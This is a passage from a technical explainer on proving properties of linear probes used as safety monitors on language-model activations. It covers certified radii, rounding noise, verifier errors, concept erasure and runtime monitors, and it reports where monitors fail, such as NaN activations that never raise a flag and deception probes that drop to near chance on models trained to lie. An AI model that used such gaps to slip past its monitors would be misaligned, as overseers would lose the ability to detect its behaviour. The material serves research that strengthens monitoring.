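Recovering the text also needs more information than a counterexample provides. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* uses the vector at every token position. The vector at position 5 depends only on the first five tokens, so if we know the first four, we can find the fifth by trying each token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a ten-token text takes at most a million trials. A verifier returns a vector for only one position, and without the earlier vectors we may have to search all 10^50 possible ten-token texts.

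Some text may still produce an activation close to the counterexample. The formula for the certified radius also works for activations that the probe fails to flag. At (3, 2), the score is 1 below the threshold and the length of w is 5, so the probe misses any harmful text whose activation is within a distance of 0.2. A counterexample further below the threshold has a larger radius, but in thousands of dimensions even a large ball may contain no activation that text can produce.

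### Do the regions contain the right sentences?

Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap. Some vectors have no corresponding sentence, and sentences with different meanings can have nearby vectors. They measured both problems for small classifiers that read sentence embeddings.

The study used the R-U-A-Robot questions and 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. As in *ANTONIO*, the researchers drew a box around each sentence and its altered versions, and they compared these boxes with plain cubes around the original sentence. The table gives the results for a classifier without special training, first for robot questions and then for medical queries.

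| Region around each sentence | Regions verified | Reworded sentences inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cube extending 0.005 each way | 89% / 98% | 2% / 0.1% |
| Cube extending 0.05 each way | 2% / 38% | 38% / 28% |
| Box around reworded versions | 12% / 62% | 48% / 29% |

The smallest cubes had the highest share of regions verified, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 reworded medical queries. The boxes contained a larger share of rewordings, but the last column counts rewordings in all regions, including those that failed verification, so the proofs cover fewer than 48% and 29%.

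A later experiment counted only verified boxes. With classifiers retrained for robustness, these boxes contained 71% of the reworded medical queries and 22% of the reworded robot questions. The 71% is weak evidence about new text, because the researchers appear to have used the same rewordings to draw the boxes. Drawing and testing the boxes both used 16 rewordings per sentence from the same generators, and the totals match exactly, at 15,530 for the medical queries. If the rewordings are the same, each verified box automatically contains its own, and the share of rewordings inside verified boxes should roughly equal the share of boxes verified. Without retraining, the two shares were nearly equal, with 58.7% of the medical boxes verified and 58.8% of the rewordings inside them.

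The study also looked for sentences with the wrong meaning inside verified regions. At most 3 of the 3,400 regions for robot questions contained one, and none of the medical regions did. One such sentence was "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?". This low rate is encouraging, but the test used a fixed set of about 40,000 reworded sentences for the robot data, so the regions could still contain others outside that set.

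The altered sentences can also introduce errors, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning. Two people checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For the robot data, they judged that 20% and 24% of Vicuna's rephrasings no longer had the right label. A region built from such rephrasings partly covers sentences that should have a different label. The two people also often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, so even human judgement doesn't give a clear boundary to verify against.

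The safeNLP benchmark comes from the same line of work. A counterexample in the competition doesn't have to correspond to a sentence, so the 662 counterexamples that solvers found don't measure how many sentences the classifiers get wrong.

The gap could be wider for probes on a host model. The embedding models in these experiments had additional training to place similar sentences close together. A general language model learns to predict the next token, and that task doesn't require its middle layers to keep paraphrases close.

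### Carrying a guarantee back to the input

We could avoid drawing regions by hand if we had a bound on the host model's sensitivity. One such bound is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input vectors by a distance s moves the activation by at most L × s. If the probe has a certified radius of 1.2 at some activation and L is 3, its classification can't change as long as the input vectors move by less than 1.2/3 = 0.4.

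*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to build image classifiers with known robustness. In one of the designs, each layer shrinks the distance between any two inputs by at least a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5, ten layers reduce a change of 1 to less than 0.001. The correct class then only needs to lead by more than the remaining change.

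Each transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, so the standard bound on how much a layer can stretch distances is 1 plus the bound for the block itself. These bounds multiply across layers. If each were 2, the bound at layer 22 would be 2²², or about 4.2 million, and a certified radius of 1.2 there would cover changes to the input vectors of only about 0.0000003. Replacing one word with another changes them far more than that, so the guarantee would cover no new text.

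Attention makes the problem worse because it multiplies values computed from the input. The larger one factor is, the more a change in the other affects the product, so a bound has to depend on the size of the input. Troxell and colleagues' bound for a single attention layer depends on the lengths of the token vectors and the size of the allowed change.

Randomised smoothing avoids these bounds. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, small changes to the input can be proven not to reverse the vote, with a small probability of error. Casadio and colleagues list methods of this kind for transformers with over 100 million parameters, using between 5,000 and 30,050 noisy copies per text. Applying this to a probe would mean running at least part of the host model thousands of times for each verdict,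 which removes the main reason to use a probe. The guarantee would also apply only to the majority vote, not to the original probe.

### How rounding changes activations

The same text can produce different activations on different runs. Computers round after most additions, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first, then adding 256, gives 258. Graphics processors may group additions differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of texts they process together, so a user's activations can depend on how many other people are using the model.

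In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri measured how much this affects probes. Khatri trained 768 probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. A third of the probes were linear and the rest were small neural networks. They classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe with a batch size of 4 and one number format, then tested it with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in bfloat16, float16 and the more precise float32.

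For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Small changes in accuracy can hide many changed verdicts, though, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. Khatri therefore also compared verdicts text by text, using probes on the final layer:

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all texts | Generated tokens matched | Generated tokens differed | Change in accuracy |
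|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. During generation, most changes happened because the text changed. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can determine which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the 20th token in a quarter of the texts. The probe then receives an activation from a different text, so no certificate for the original activation applies.

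When Khatri used float32 and varied only the batch size, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed and the generated tokens stayed the same. But float32 uses twice the memory of the 16-bit formats, so the two larger models no longer fit on the graphics processor used for the other runs. Developers can also use software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, or run the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

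These results may be too optimistic for safety monitors. Film reviews and spam are fairly easy to classify, and a monitor with a 1% false positive rate may have many texts close to its threshold. The batches were also small compared with those of a commercial service.

### How much margin does rounding require?

In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved a prompt's activation by a median of 1.3% of its length for Llama, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Gemma. To guarantee that a 1% move never changes the verdict, the certified radius must be larger than 1% of the activation's length. The activation (4, 1) from the earlier example has a length of 4.12, so it needs a radius of about 0.04, and its certified radius is 1.2.

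The requirement is harder to meet in high dimensions. If b and t are both 0, the certified radius divided by the activation's length equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and x, so this value must exceed 0.01. In 4,096 dimensions, it is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, for two random directions. The rounding margin is therefore more than half the size of the score that a random vector of the same length would typically get.

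This margin covers noise in the worst possible direction. Noise in a random direction typically changes the score by only 1/64 as much, since √4096 = 64. For an activation of length 100 and a w of length 1, the change is about 0.016 instead of 1.

The measurements let us estimate what share of texts a worst-case guarantee would exclude. Khatri found that changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered 0.14% of verdicts at the prompt. If the noise has a random direction and the scores are evenly spread near the threshold, about 160 times as many texts, or 22%, lie within the worst-case margin, and we couldn't certify any of them. The true share may be lower, because Khatri also found that the noise is stronger along the directions in which activations vary most. A probe that reads those directions gets more noise than this estimate assumes, which brings the worst case closer to what happens in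 practice.

Even a 1% margin isn't a full guarantee, because for a model whose median move is 1%, half of the measured moves were larger. A proof would need a bound on the largest possible move, which means tracking rounding errors through every operation in the host model. If that bound doubled with each layer, it would again be useless. The measured noise grew by a median of only 1% per layer, but a proof can't use that figure as a bound because it was only observed on ordinary inputs.

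The rounding error in the probe's own sum is much easier to bound. In float32, each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, so adding 8,192 products can shift the score by at most about 0.05% of the sum of their absolute values. If the proof leaves that much room above the threshold, it also holds for the rounded sum. If the probe adds the products in bfloat16 instead, the same formula gives an error bound larger than the sum of absolute values, which is too large to guarantee that the score stays above the threshold.

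Float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and some of Gemma's activations exceed this limit. In Khatri's float16 runs, every stored Gemma activation from the middle layer onwards was "not a number", a special value that marks an invalid result. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, any test of whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns false, so a monitor that only checks for scores above t would never raise a flag for these activations, even if a certificate correctly showed that it should.

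### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are programs that also round numbers, and they can contain bugs. Their mistakes are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer to most test problems. Troxell and colleagues therefore created problems with known answers. For instance, they calculated exactly how far an input to a small network can move before its label changes, and chose a region slightly smaller than that.

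When the region extended 99.9% of the way to this limit, several verifiers reported counterexamples that don't exist, mainly because they allowed for small numerical errors. The researchers also found that a bug in one popular verifier led to false proofs on problems where a counterexample did exist. The developers have since fixed the bug.

The verification contest changed its rules in 2026 to deal with numerical errors. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification's limits by only a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers count as correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the input region. The network's output, computed in a fixed software environment, may still miss the required value by up to 0.0001. A tool that submits such a near miss gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result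 to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

If the lowest score in a region is 0.00005 above the threshold, the property holds, but a tool that returns the lowest-scoring point as a counterexample gets the same credit as a tool that proves the property. The organisers acknowledge that their reference calculation also rounds, so such borderline cases have no definitive answer. A developer verifying a probe can avoid the problem by requiring the lowest score to exceed the threshold by a clear margin.

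Large verifiers are too complex to prove correct directly, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues check the verifier's results in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, can output its proof as a tree of cases, with a list of multipliers that rules out a counterexample in each final case. The researchers wrote a separate checker for these proofs that uses exact arithmetic, and used the theorem prover Imandra to prove that it never accepts a false proof. The checker took on average between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as Marabou's original verification and checking.

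A linear probe needs no tree, because there is only one case. Every finite number a computer stores is an exact fraction. For example, float32 stores 0.1 as 13,421,773/134,217,728. The lowest score over a box is a sum of products of such fractions, so a short program can recompute it without rounding. For a ball, we can avoid the square root in the length of w by comparing squares. At (4, 1), a radius of 1.19 is valid because 1.19² × 25 = 35.4025, which is less than 6² = 36.

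Exact checking also works if the solver's multipliers are slightly off. In the earlier linear programming example, the correct multipliers were 3 and 1. Suppose the solver returns 2.9999 and 1.0001. Adding up the inequalities with these multipliers gives 2.9999x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ 2.49965. The probe's score contains 3x₁, so a term of 0.0001x₁ is missing. Since x₁ is at least 3 in this region, that term adds at least 0.0003. The score is therefore at least 0.49995, which still proves that the probe flags the whole region.

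### What a certificate should state

Fine-tuning the host model changes its activations, and so does quantising it (storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory). The certificate remains true, but activations from the texts it was meant to cover may now fall outside the certified region. Khatri varied the number format of the calculations but didn't study quantised models, so the small effects at the prompt don't show that a probe is safe to keep after quantisation. The developer should recompute the activations, check how many still fall in the region and, if necessary, draw a new one.

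Smaller details, such as input scaling, can also make a proof inapplicable to the deployed probe. Khatri's probes, for example, subtract a mean μᵢ from each coordinate i and divide by a standard deviation σᵢ before applying the weights, so the weight on the unscaled coordinate is wᵢ/σᵢ. A proof that uses wᵢ with a region of unscaled activations verifies a different classifier.

A certificate should therefore include at least the following information:

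| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weights, constant and threshold | Moving the threshold changes verdicts even if the weights stay the same |
| Host model version, including fine-tuning and quantisation | Another version produces different activations from the same text |
| Layer and counting convention | Some software counts the token embeddings as layer 0, so "layer 22" can refer to two different vectors |
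| Token position | A proof for the last prompt token doesn't cover generated tokens or an average over tokens |
| Preprocessing | Prompt templates change the text, and rescaling changes the effective weights |
| Precision and batch sizes | These determine how much margin the proof must leave for rounding |
| Region, with the share of new texts that fall inside | The exact limits let others recheck the proof, and the share shows how much real text it covers |

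## What can be proved about every linear probe at once?

A certificate for one linear probe doesn't show whether other weights would work better on the same activations. Some theorems settle this for all weights, constants and thresholds at once. These theorems depend only on the activations and their labels, so they are closer than a single-probe certificate to claims about what the host model encodes.

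### Can any linear probe separate the two classes?

Linear programming can determine whether some linear probe classifies a set of labelled activations perfectly. The solver searches for weights w and a bias b such that w·x + b is at least 1 for every positive activation x and at most −1 for every negative one. If it finds them, anyone can check them by scoring each example.

If no such probe exists, the solver can return a point that lies in the convex hulls of both classes. In the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, for example, the positive activations are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the negative ones are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs have the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). A linear probe that flagged both positive examples and neither negative one would have to score this midpoint both above the threshold and not above it, so no linear probe can classify all four correctly.

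A hyperplane can always separate two convex sets that don't intersect (the separating hyperplane theorem, covered in the lecture notes by Ahmadi and Hall, 2017). So if no linear probe can separate two classes of examples, their convex hulls must share a point. For activations with d coordinates, proving that no probe can separate the classes never takes more than d + 2 of the examples, or 4,098 when d is 4,096.

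*On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) points out that rounding makes inseparability harder to prove than separability. A solver may return two weighted averages that agree to eight decimal places even though the hulls are a tiny distance apart, so a proof requires exact fractions.

Inseparability only rules out a perfect probe. One mislabelled text can make the examples inseparable, and a probe with 99.9% accuracy may still exist. To prove more, a developer can look for several inseparable groups of examples that don't overlap. Every linear probe makes at least one mistake in each group, so finding 50 such groups proves that every linear probe makes at least 50 mistakes.

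*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends such certificates from individual examples to whole regions. It divides a model's representation space into polytopes, one for each token, and treats a category of tokens as the union of their polytopes. Two categories are separable with a margin exactly when there are a direction v, a constant α and a list of multipliers for each polytope which prove that v·z is below α for every point z in one category and above α for every point z in the other. The multipliers play the same role in the linear programming certificates for a single probe.

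For a simple enough model, a proof can cover every activation the model produces. Suppose a model represents each statement of the form "X is in Y" as a vector for X plus a vector for Y. The true statements "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" then have the same midpoint as the false statements "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France", so no linear probe can separate true from false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for a toy transformer without layer normalisation, for any parameter values.

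A linear probe can succeed if the vectors are normalised. Every vector in the toy model has the same amount of one fixed component, and dividing by the vector's length makes that component smaller in longer vectors. If true and false statements produce vectors of different lengths, a probe can separate them using this component alone.

### How many labellings can a linear probe fit?

Finding a perfect probe may reveal nothing about the concept, because with enough coordinates a linear probe can fit almost any labels. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that a linear classifier can fit. For N points with d coordinates, and a classifier with a constant term, the number is

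2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The points must be in general position, which for N > d means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) explains the proof, which adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that fits the existing labels can pass through the new point, we can shift it slightly to put the point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise, it extends in only one way. Forcing the hyperplane through the new point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend in two ways is the count for N points with d − 1 coordinates. Adding this to the count for N points with d coordinates gives the count for N + 1 points with d coordinates.

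For the four corners of a square, the formula shows that a linear probe can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are XOR and its negation.

A linear probe on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3.1-8B can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 activations in general position, and exactly half of the labellings of 8,194. The proportion it can fit falls sharply, from about 98% at 8,000 activations to about 1% at 8,400.

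Perfect accuracy on 4,000 training texts therefore proves nothing about the concept, because some linear probe would fit coin-toss labels equally well. Control tasks test for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. With 20,000 texts, the chance that any linear probe could fit random labels perfectly is below 1 in 10^1,600, so a perfect fit would show that the labels are related to the activations. The probe could still be detecting something that only correlates with the concept, such as text length.

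Real activations may not be in general position. For example, if two texts with different labels have the same activation at the token the probe reads, no probe can classify both correctly. Reed and Marks (1999) also note in *Neural Smithing* that two well-separated clusters are separable however many points they contain.

Probes that fit the same training data perfectly may classify new texts differently. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one perfect separator puts it in the positive class and another puts it in the negative class. If every separable labelling is equally likely, about 98% of new activations are ambiguous after 8,194 training examples, and about 11% are after 40,960. These shares are probably too high for real concepts, because Cover doesn't account for clustering or for how training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes.

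### When can no linear probe beat a constant?

To show that a concept is absent, we need a stronger result than inseparability. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove when linear probes gain nothing from the activations:

Every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss.

The theorem assumes that the activations have a finite mean and that every class has positive probability. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores. The logistic loss used to train most probes is convex. The class means are equal exactly when every activation coordinate has zero covariance with the label, which we can check in one pass over the data.

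If the class means are equal and the loss is convex, some constant score does at least as well as any given linear probe. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score in a class with the class's average score never raises the expected loss. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, so when the means are equal, this replacement gives every text the same score.

For the converse, at w = 0 and the best constant, the derivative of the expected logistic loss with respect to w is p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁), where p is the share of positive examples and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. If the means differ, a small step from w = 0 in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the best constant isn't optimal among linear probes.

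In the XOR example, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5). Logistic regression therefore learns w = 0 and gives every point a probability of 1/2. But a probe with two hidden units can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is 0 for both positive examples and 1 for both negative ones. The theorem rules out a linear probe with a lower loss, but the activations can still contain information about the concept.

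Equal class means don't rule out an accurate linear probe, because the error rate isn't a convex loss. In the XOR example, the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 classifies three of the four points correctly, while a constant gets only two. The difference can be much larger. Suppose a probe gives 99 harmful texts a score of 1, one harmful text a score of −99 and every harmless text a score of 0. Both classes have a mean score of 0, but a threshold of 0.5 catches 99% of the harmful texts with no false alarms. Logistic regression would miss this probe because the text scored −99 would add too much to the loss.

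*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that AUROC can differ from 0.5 even if the means are equal. The claim in the abstract of *LEACE* that it prevents "all linear classifiers from detecting a concept" is true only if we measure detection by a convex loss.

### Making the class means equal

Belrose and colleagues also show how to edit activations so that the theorem applies. Their method, LEACE, changes the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For two classes, the formula simplifies to

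r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. The fraction differs by exactly 1 between the two class means, so subtracting that multiple of δ moves both to the same point.

For example, let δ be (1, 0), let μ be (0, 0), and let x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5 between them. The formula then replaces x₁ with half of x₂, so (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). Setting x₁ to 0 would also make the means equal, but the average squared change would be 1 instead of 0.75. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept direction from a model's activations, a common way of steering it, is the same as applying LEACE when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have zero mean and unit variance.

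Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This experiment suggests that the model relies on the erased information. The theorem does not prove this, because it covers only linear predictors and the rest of the network is nonlinear.

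Even the smallest edit that stops every linear probe from detecting a concept can erase the whole representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the concept is a vector with as many coordinates as the representation, and the matrix of covariances between the two is invertible. Exact LEACE then maps every representation to zero, even though some of the covariances are small.

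### What remains after erasure

The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to fit the eraser, but not automatically for new data, as He and colleagues point out. In thousands of dimensions, it can fail by a wide margin on new data. Suppose the activations in each class are Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates and the same covariance, the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.92, and a developer fits LEACE on 5,000 texts from each class. Sampling errors in the two class means tilt the direction that LEACE removes, so the best linear probe on the erased activations would still reach an AUROC of about 0.78 on new texts.

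Equal overall means can also hide differences within subgroups. Suppose that 80% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless texts are in French, that the rest are in English, and that one coordinate has these average values after erasure:

| | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −2 | 3 |
| Harmless | −5 | 0 |

The overall mean is −1 for both classes, since 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1 and 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. But within each language, harmful texts score 3 points higher on average than harmless ones, so anyone who knows which language a text is in can still use the coordinate to detect harm.

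He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If harmful and harmless texts had equal means within each language, their overall means would still differ by (0.8 − 0.2) times the gap between the French and English means, because the two classes contain different shares of French. That difference is zero only if the French and English means are equal. So when two properties are associated, an eraser that removes one of them both overall and within each group must also remove any difference in means for the other. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE to preserve the activations' covariance with a chosen task, so if that covariance isn't zero, its method must leave some within-group signal.

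He and colleagues found such signals in image embeddings, the vectors that a vision model computes. They tested four vision models on 85 pairs of face attributes, and differences within groups remained after LEACE in all four. They also tested chest X-rays, where the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An attack that ignored the diagnosis made the erasure seem successful, because it detected the tube less well than a guess from the diagnosis alone. Their variant, TC-LEACE, makes the means equal within each group but may leave the overall means different.

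### Guarantees for new texts

A test on held-out texts gives the simplest guarantee about a probe's errors on new texts. If a probe's true error rate is p, it makes no errors on n independent texts with probability (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. A developer who sees no errors on 300 texts can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The same bound applies to the share of harmful texts the probe misses only if all 300 texts are harmful.

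The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, but it holds only if the developer fixes the probe and its threshold before looking at the test results. If the developer tries 20 probes on the same texts and picks one that makes no errors, the bound rises to about 6/n.

Without held-out texts, a bound has to hold for every probe that training could have produced. A probe with 4,096 weights and a constant, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^65,552 possible versions. The chance that at least one version with an error rate above p labels all n training texts correctly is at most 2^65,552 × (1 − p)^n. This is below 5% when p is more than about 45,440/n, so proving an error rate below 1% takes about 4.5 million training texts, compared with 300 held-out ones. More refined bounds count the different ways probes can label the texts, as Cover did, instead of counting the probes, but they still require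 many more texts than weights.

In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) proved both kinds of bound in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They applied the bounds to a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a test accuracy of 95.7%. The bound from 40,000 held-out images guaranteed an accuracy of 94%, but the one from 240,000 training images guaranteed only 53%. Storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 16 reduced the number of possible networks and raised the second guarantee to 77%. Coq rules out errors in the argument, but it can't check whether the images are independent samples from the right source.

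A probe can also come with a guarantee if it is allowed to express uncertainty. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) built linear probes that classify statements as true, false or neither, and added conformal prediction. This method returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It measures how unusual the correct label's score is for each of n held-out statements, sets a cutoff that about 90% of them meet, and includes every label that meets the cutoff for a new statement. A new statement from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so its correct label is included at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds on average over all statements and may fail for particular topics. The size of the sets matters too, because a set with all three labels always contains the right one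 but is useless.

### What happens when the texts change?

The statistical guarantees assume that new texts come from the same source as the test texts. If 10% of the texts in deployment are of a kind missing from the test, the probe could get all of them wrong, adding up to 10 percentage points to its error rate. An attacker who chooses texts to fool the probe can raise the error rate further. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested common truth probes on 16 language models, using statements about cities, medicines and word definitions, and found that the probes didn't transfer reliably. The deception probes that Cooney and colleagues tested likewise dropped to near chance on models trained to lie.

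Erasure can fail when the mix of texts changes, even if each kind of text keeps the same activations. In the language example, if the share of French among harmful texts falls from 80% to 50%, the mean for harmful texts rises from −1 to 0.5, while the mean for harmless texts stays at −1. A linear probe can then outperform a constant prediction again.

Changing the model that computes the activations causes a similar problem. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that if an encoder keeps training after the eraser is fixed, it can move the private information into directions that the eraser doesn't remove. Its method therefore refits the eraser every five passes through the training data.

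Adding a single text can also make two separable classes inseparable. But a proof that two classes are inseparable still holds when texts are added, as long as the original texts keep the same labels and activations, because new texts can't remove a point that the two convex hulls share.

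## Can a proof connect the probe to what the model does next?

A certificate for a linear probe doesn't depend on the model's later layers. To prove something about the model's behaviour, we have to verify the probe together with the layers between it and the output. We would then prove that no activation in the region both triggers the probe and causes those layers to produce an unwanted output.

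### A car that shouldn't steer left in a right-hand bend

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) attempted such proofs for a neural network from the car maker Audi that computes an autonomous vehicle's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. One goal was to prove that its output never directs the vehicle far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as constraints on millions of pixels, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise such bends from the activations of neurons in a layer close to the output. This classifier serves as the probe, though it doesn't have to be linear.

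A solver then looks for an activation at that layer that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend but the remaining layers turn into "far left". If none exists, the network never suggests steering far left for an image that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend, because every image produces some activation at that layer. The solver can therefore ignore the earlier layers, which do most of the computation. The remaining layers contained only linear operations, ReLUs and batch normalisation, so exact solvers could handle them.

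The lemma works in only one direction, because an activation that the solver finds may not come from any image. One way to exclude some of these activations is to propagate bounds on the pixels through the network, which gives a region guaranteed to contain every reachable activation. But if each pixel can take any value, the region also includes activations from textureless images that no road camera would record.

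Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. The resulting box was often still too large for a proof, so in some cases they also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. If two neurons both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.2, the limits on their difference cut off two corners of the box.

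The proof covers only activations inside the region built from training images, and new images may produce activations outside it. The vehicle can check for this while driving by comparing each new activation with the recorded limits. If a value lies outside them, a monitor warns that the proof doesn't apply. Engineers call this approach assume-guarantee reasoning.

Under this condition, the researchers proved that the network never suggests steering far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in one, and they suspect the fault is in the network. For some other properties, they did not reach the proof stage. When they tried to detect traffic in adjacent lanes from the late layers, the classifier did barely better than chance. They explain that a network trained to output a waypoint discards information it doesn't need for that before the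 last layers. The choice of layer is therefore a compromise, since a later layer leaves less of the network to verify but may no longer contain information about the property.

The guarantee also depends on how many right-hand bends the classifier misses, because the proof doesn't cover those images. False alarms make the proof harder but can't invalidate it. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it, Cheng and colleagues give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ. This figure can overstate how well the proof covers bends, because γ is a share of all images. If 10% of images show right-hand bends and the classifier misses one bend in 20, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee has a probability of 99.5%, but the proof leaves out 5% of the bends. The deception probe missed about 27% of the deceptive role-play answers in the UK AI Security Institute's test,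 so any proof about "whenever the probe raises a flag" would leave out those answers too.

### Monitoring the region

A monitor is practical only if it rarely raises false alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested monitors on a laboratory race track, where small changes in lighting could push activations outside the recorded limits. The best ordinary monitor raised a false alarm on 0.62% of normal images.

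To reduce this number, Cheng calculated how much each neuron's value could change if every input value changed by up to an amount Δ, and widened the limits accordingly. A warning then proves that no training image lies within Δ of the new one. False alarms fell to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected dark scenes, construction sites and ice on the track about as often as before. However, some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a warning. Wider limits also enlarge the region that a proof must cover, so the solver is more likely to find a counterexample.

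For a language model, a monitor built this way could raise far more alarms, since Llama's box excluded 77 of 100 new harmful records.

Instead of relying on a proof, the vehicle could check directly for a far-left steering suggestion in a right-hand bend, but that would catch the mistake only when it happens.

### Checking concepts named in words

The Audi proof goes from a concept to an output, while *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) goes from an output to concepts. One of its specifications requires that whenever an image classifier predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger in the classifier's activation than the concept "ears". A violation would suggest that the classifier can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons.

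They took each concept's direction from CLIP instead of training a probe for it. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. The direction for "metallic" is the average of the vectors of captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object". They also fitted a linear map plus a constant from the classifier's activations to CLIP's image vectors. The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between the mapped activation z and the concept's direction q, z·q/(‖z‖‖q‖).

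Dividing by ‖z‖ makes each strength nonlinear, but ‖z‖ cancels when we compare two concepts. "Wheels is stronger than ears" is therefore a linear inequality in the classifier's activation, which makes it a linear probe with weights that come from captions. The classifier, a ResNet18 with ten classes, ends in a single linear layer, so "the prediction is truck" is nine more linear inequalities. A linear program can therefore check each specification in full, and each check took at most a few seconds.

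The proofs mostly failed. Mangal and colleagues tested only specifications that held for more than 95% of the training images. They tested them over boxes drawn around the activations of a class or of similar images within it. For trucks and cars, every specification held only in boxes that contained a single image. They then applied the method to CLIP itself, with boxes extending 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the class mean, and found a counterexample every time.

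These failures are weak evidence about ordinary images. If CLIP's 512 coordinates were independent and Gaussian, even the largest of these boxes would contain only about one in 20 billion images of the class, and its corners would be far from any of those images. The specification also depends on how accurately the ResNet's activations are mapped to CLIP's. In one case, CLIP correctly recognised a plane that the ResNet mistook for a ship, but the activation mapped from the ResNet was also classified as a ship. A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), replaces formal proof with statistics on how often such specifications hold, and uses them to locate faults and monitor the model in operation.

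### The last layer of a language model

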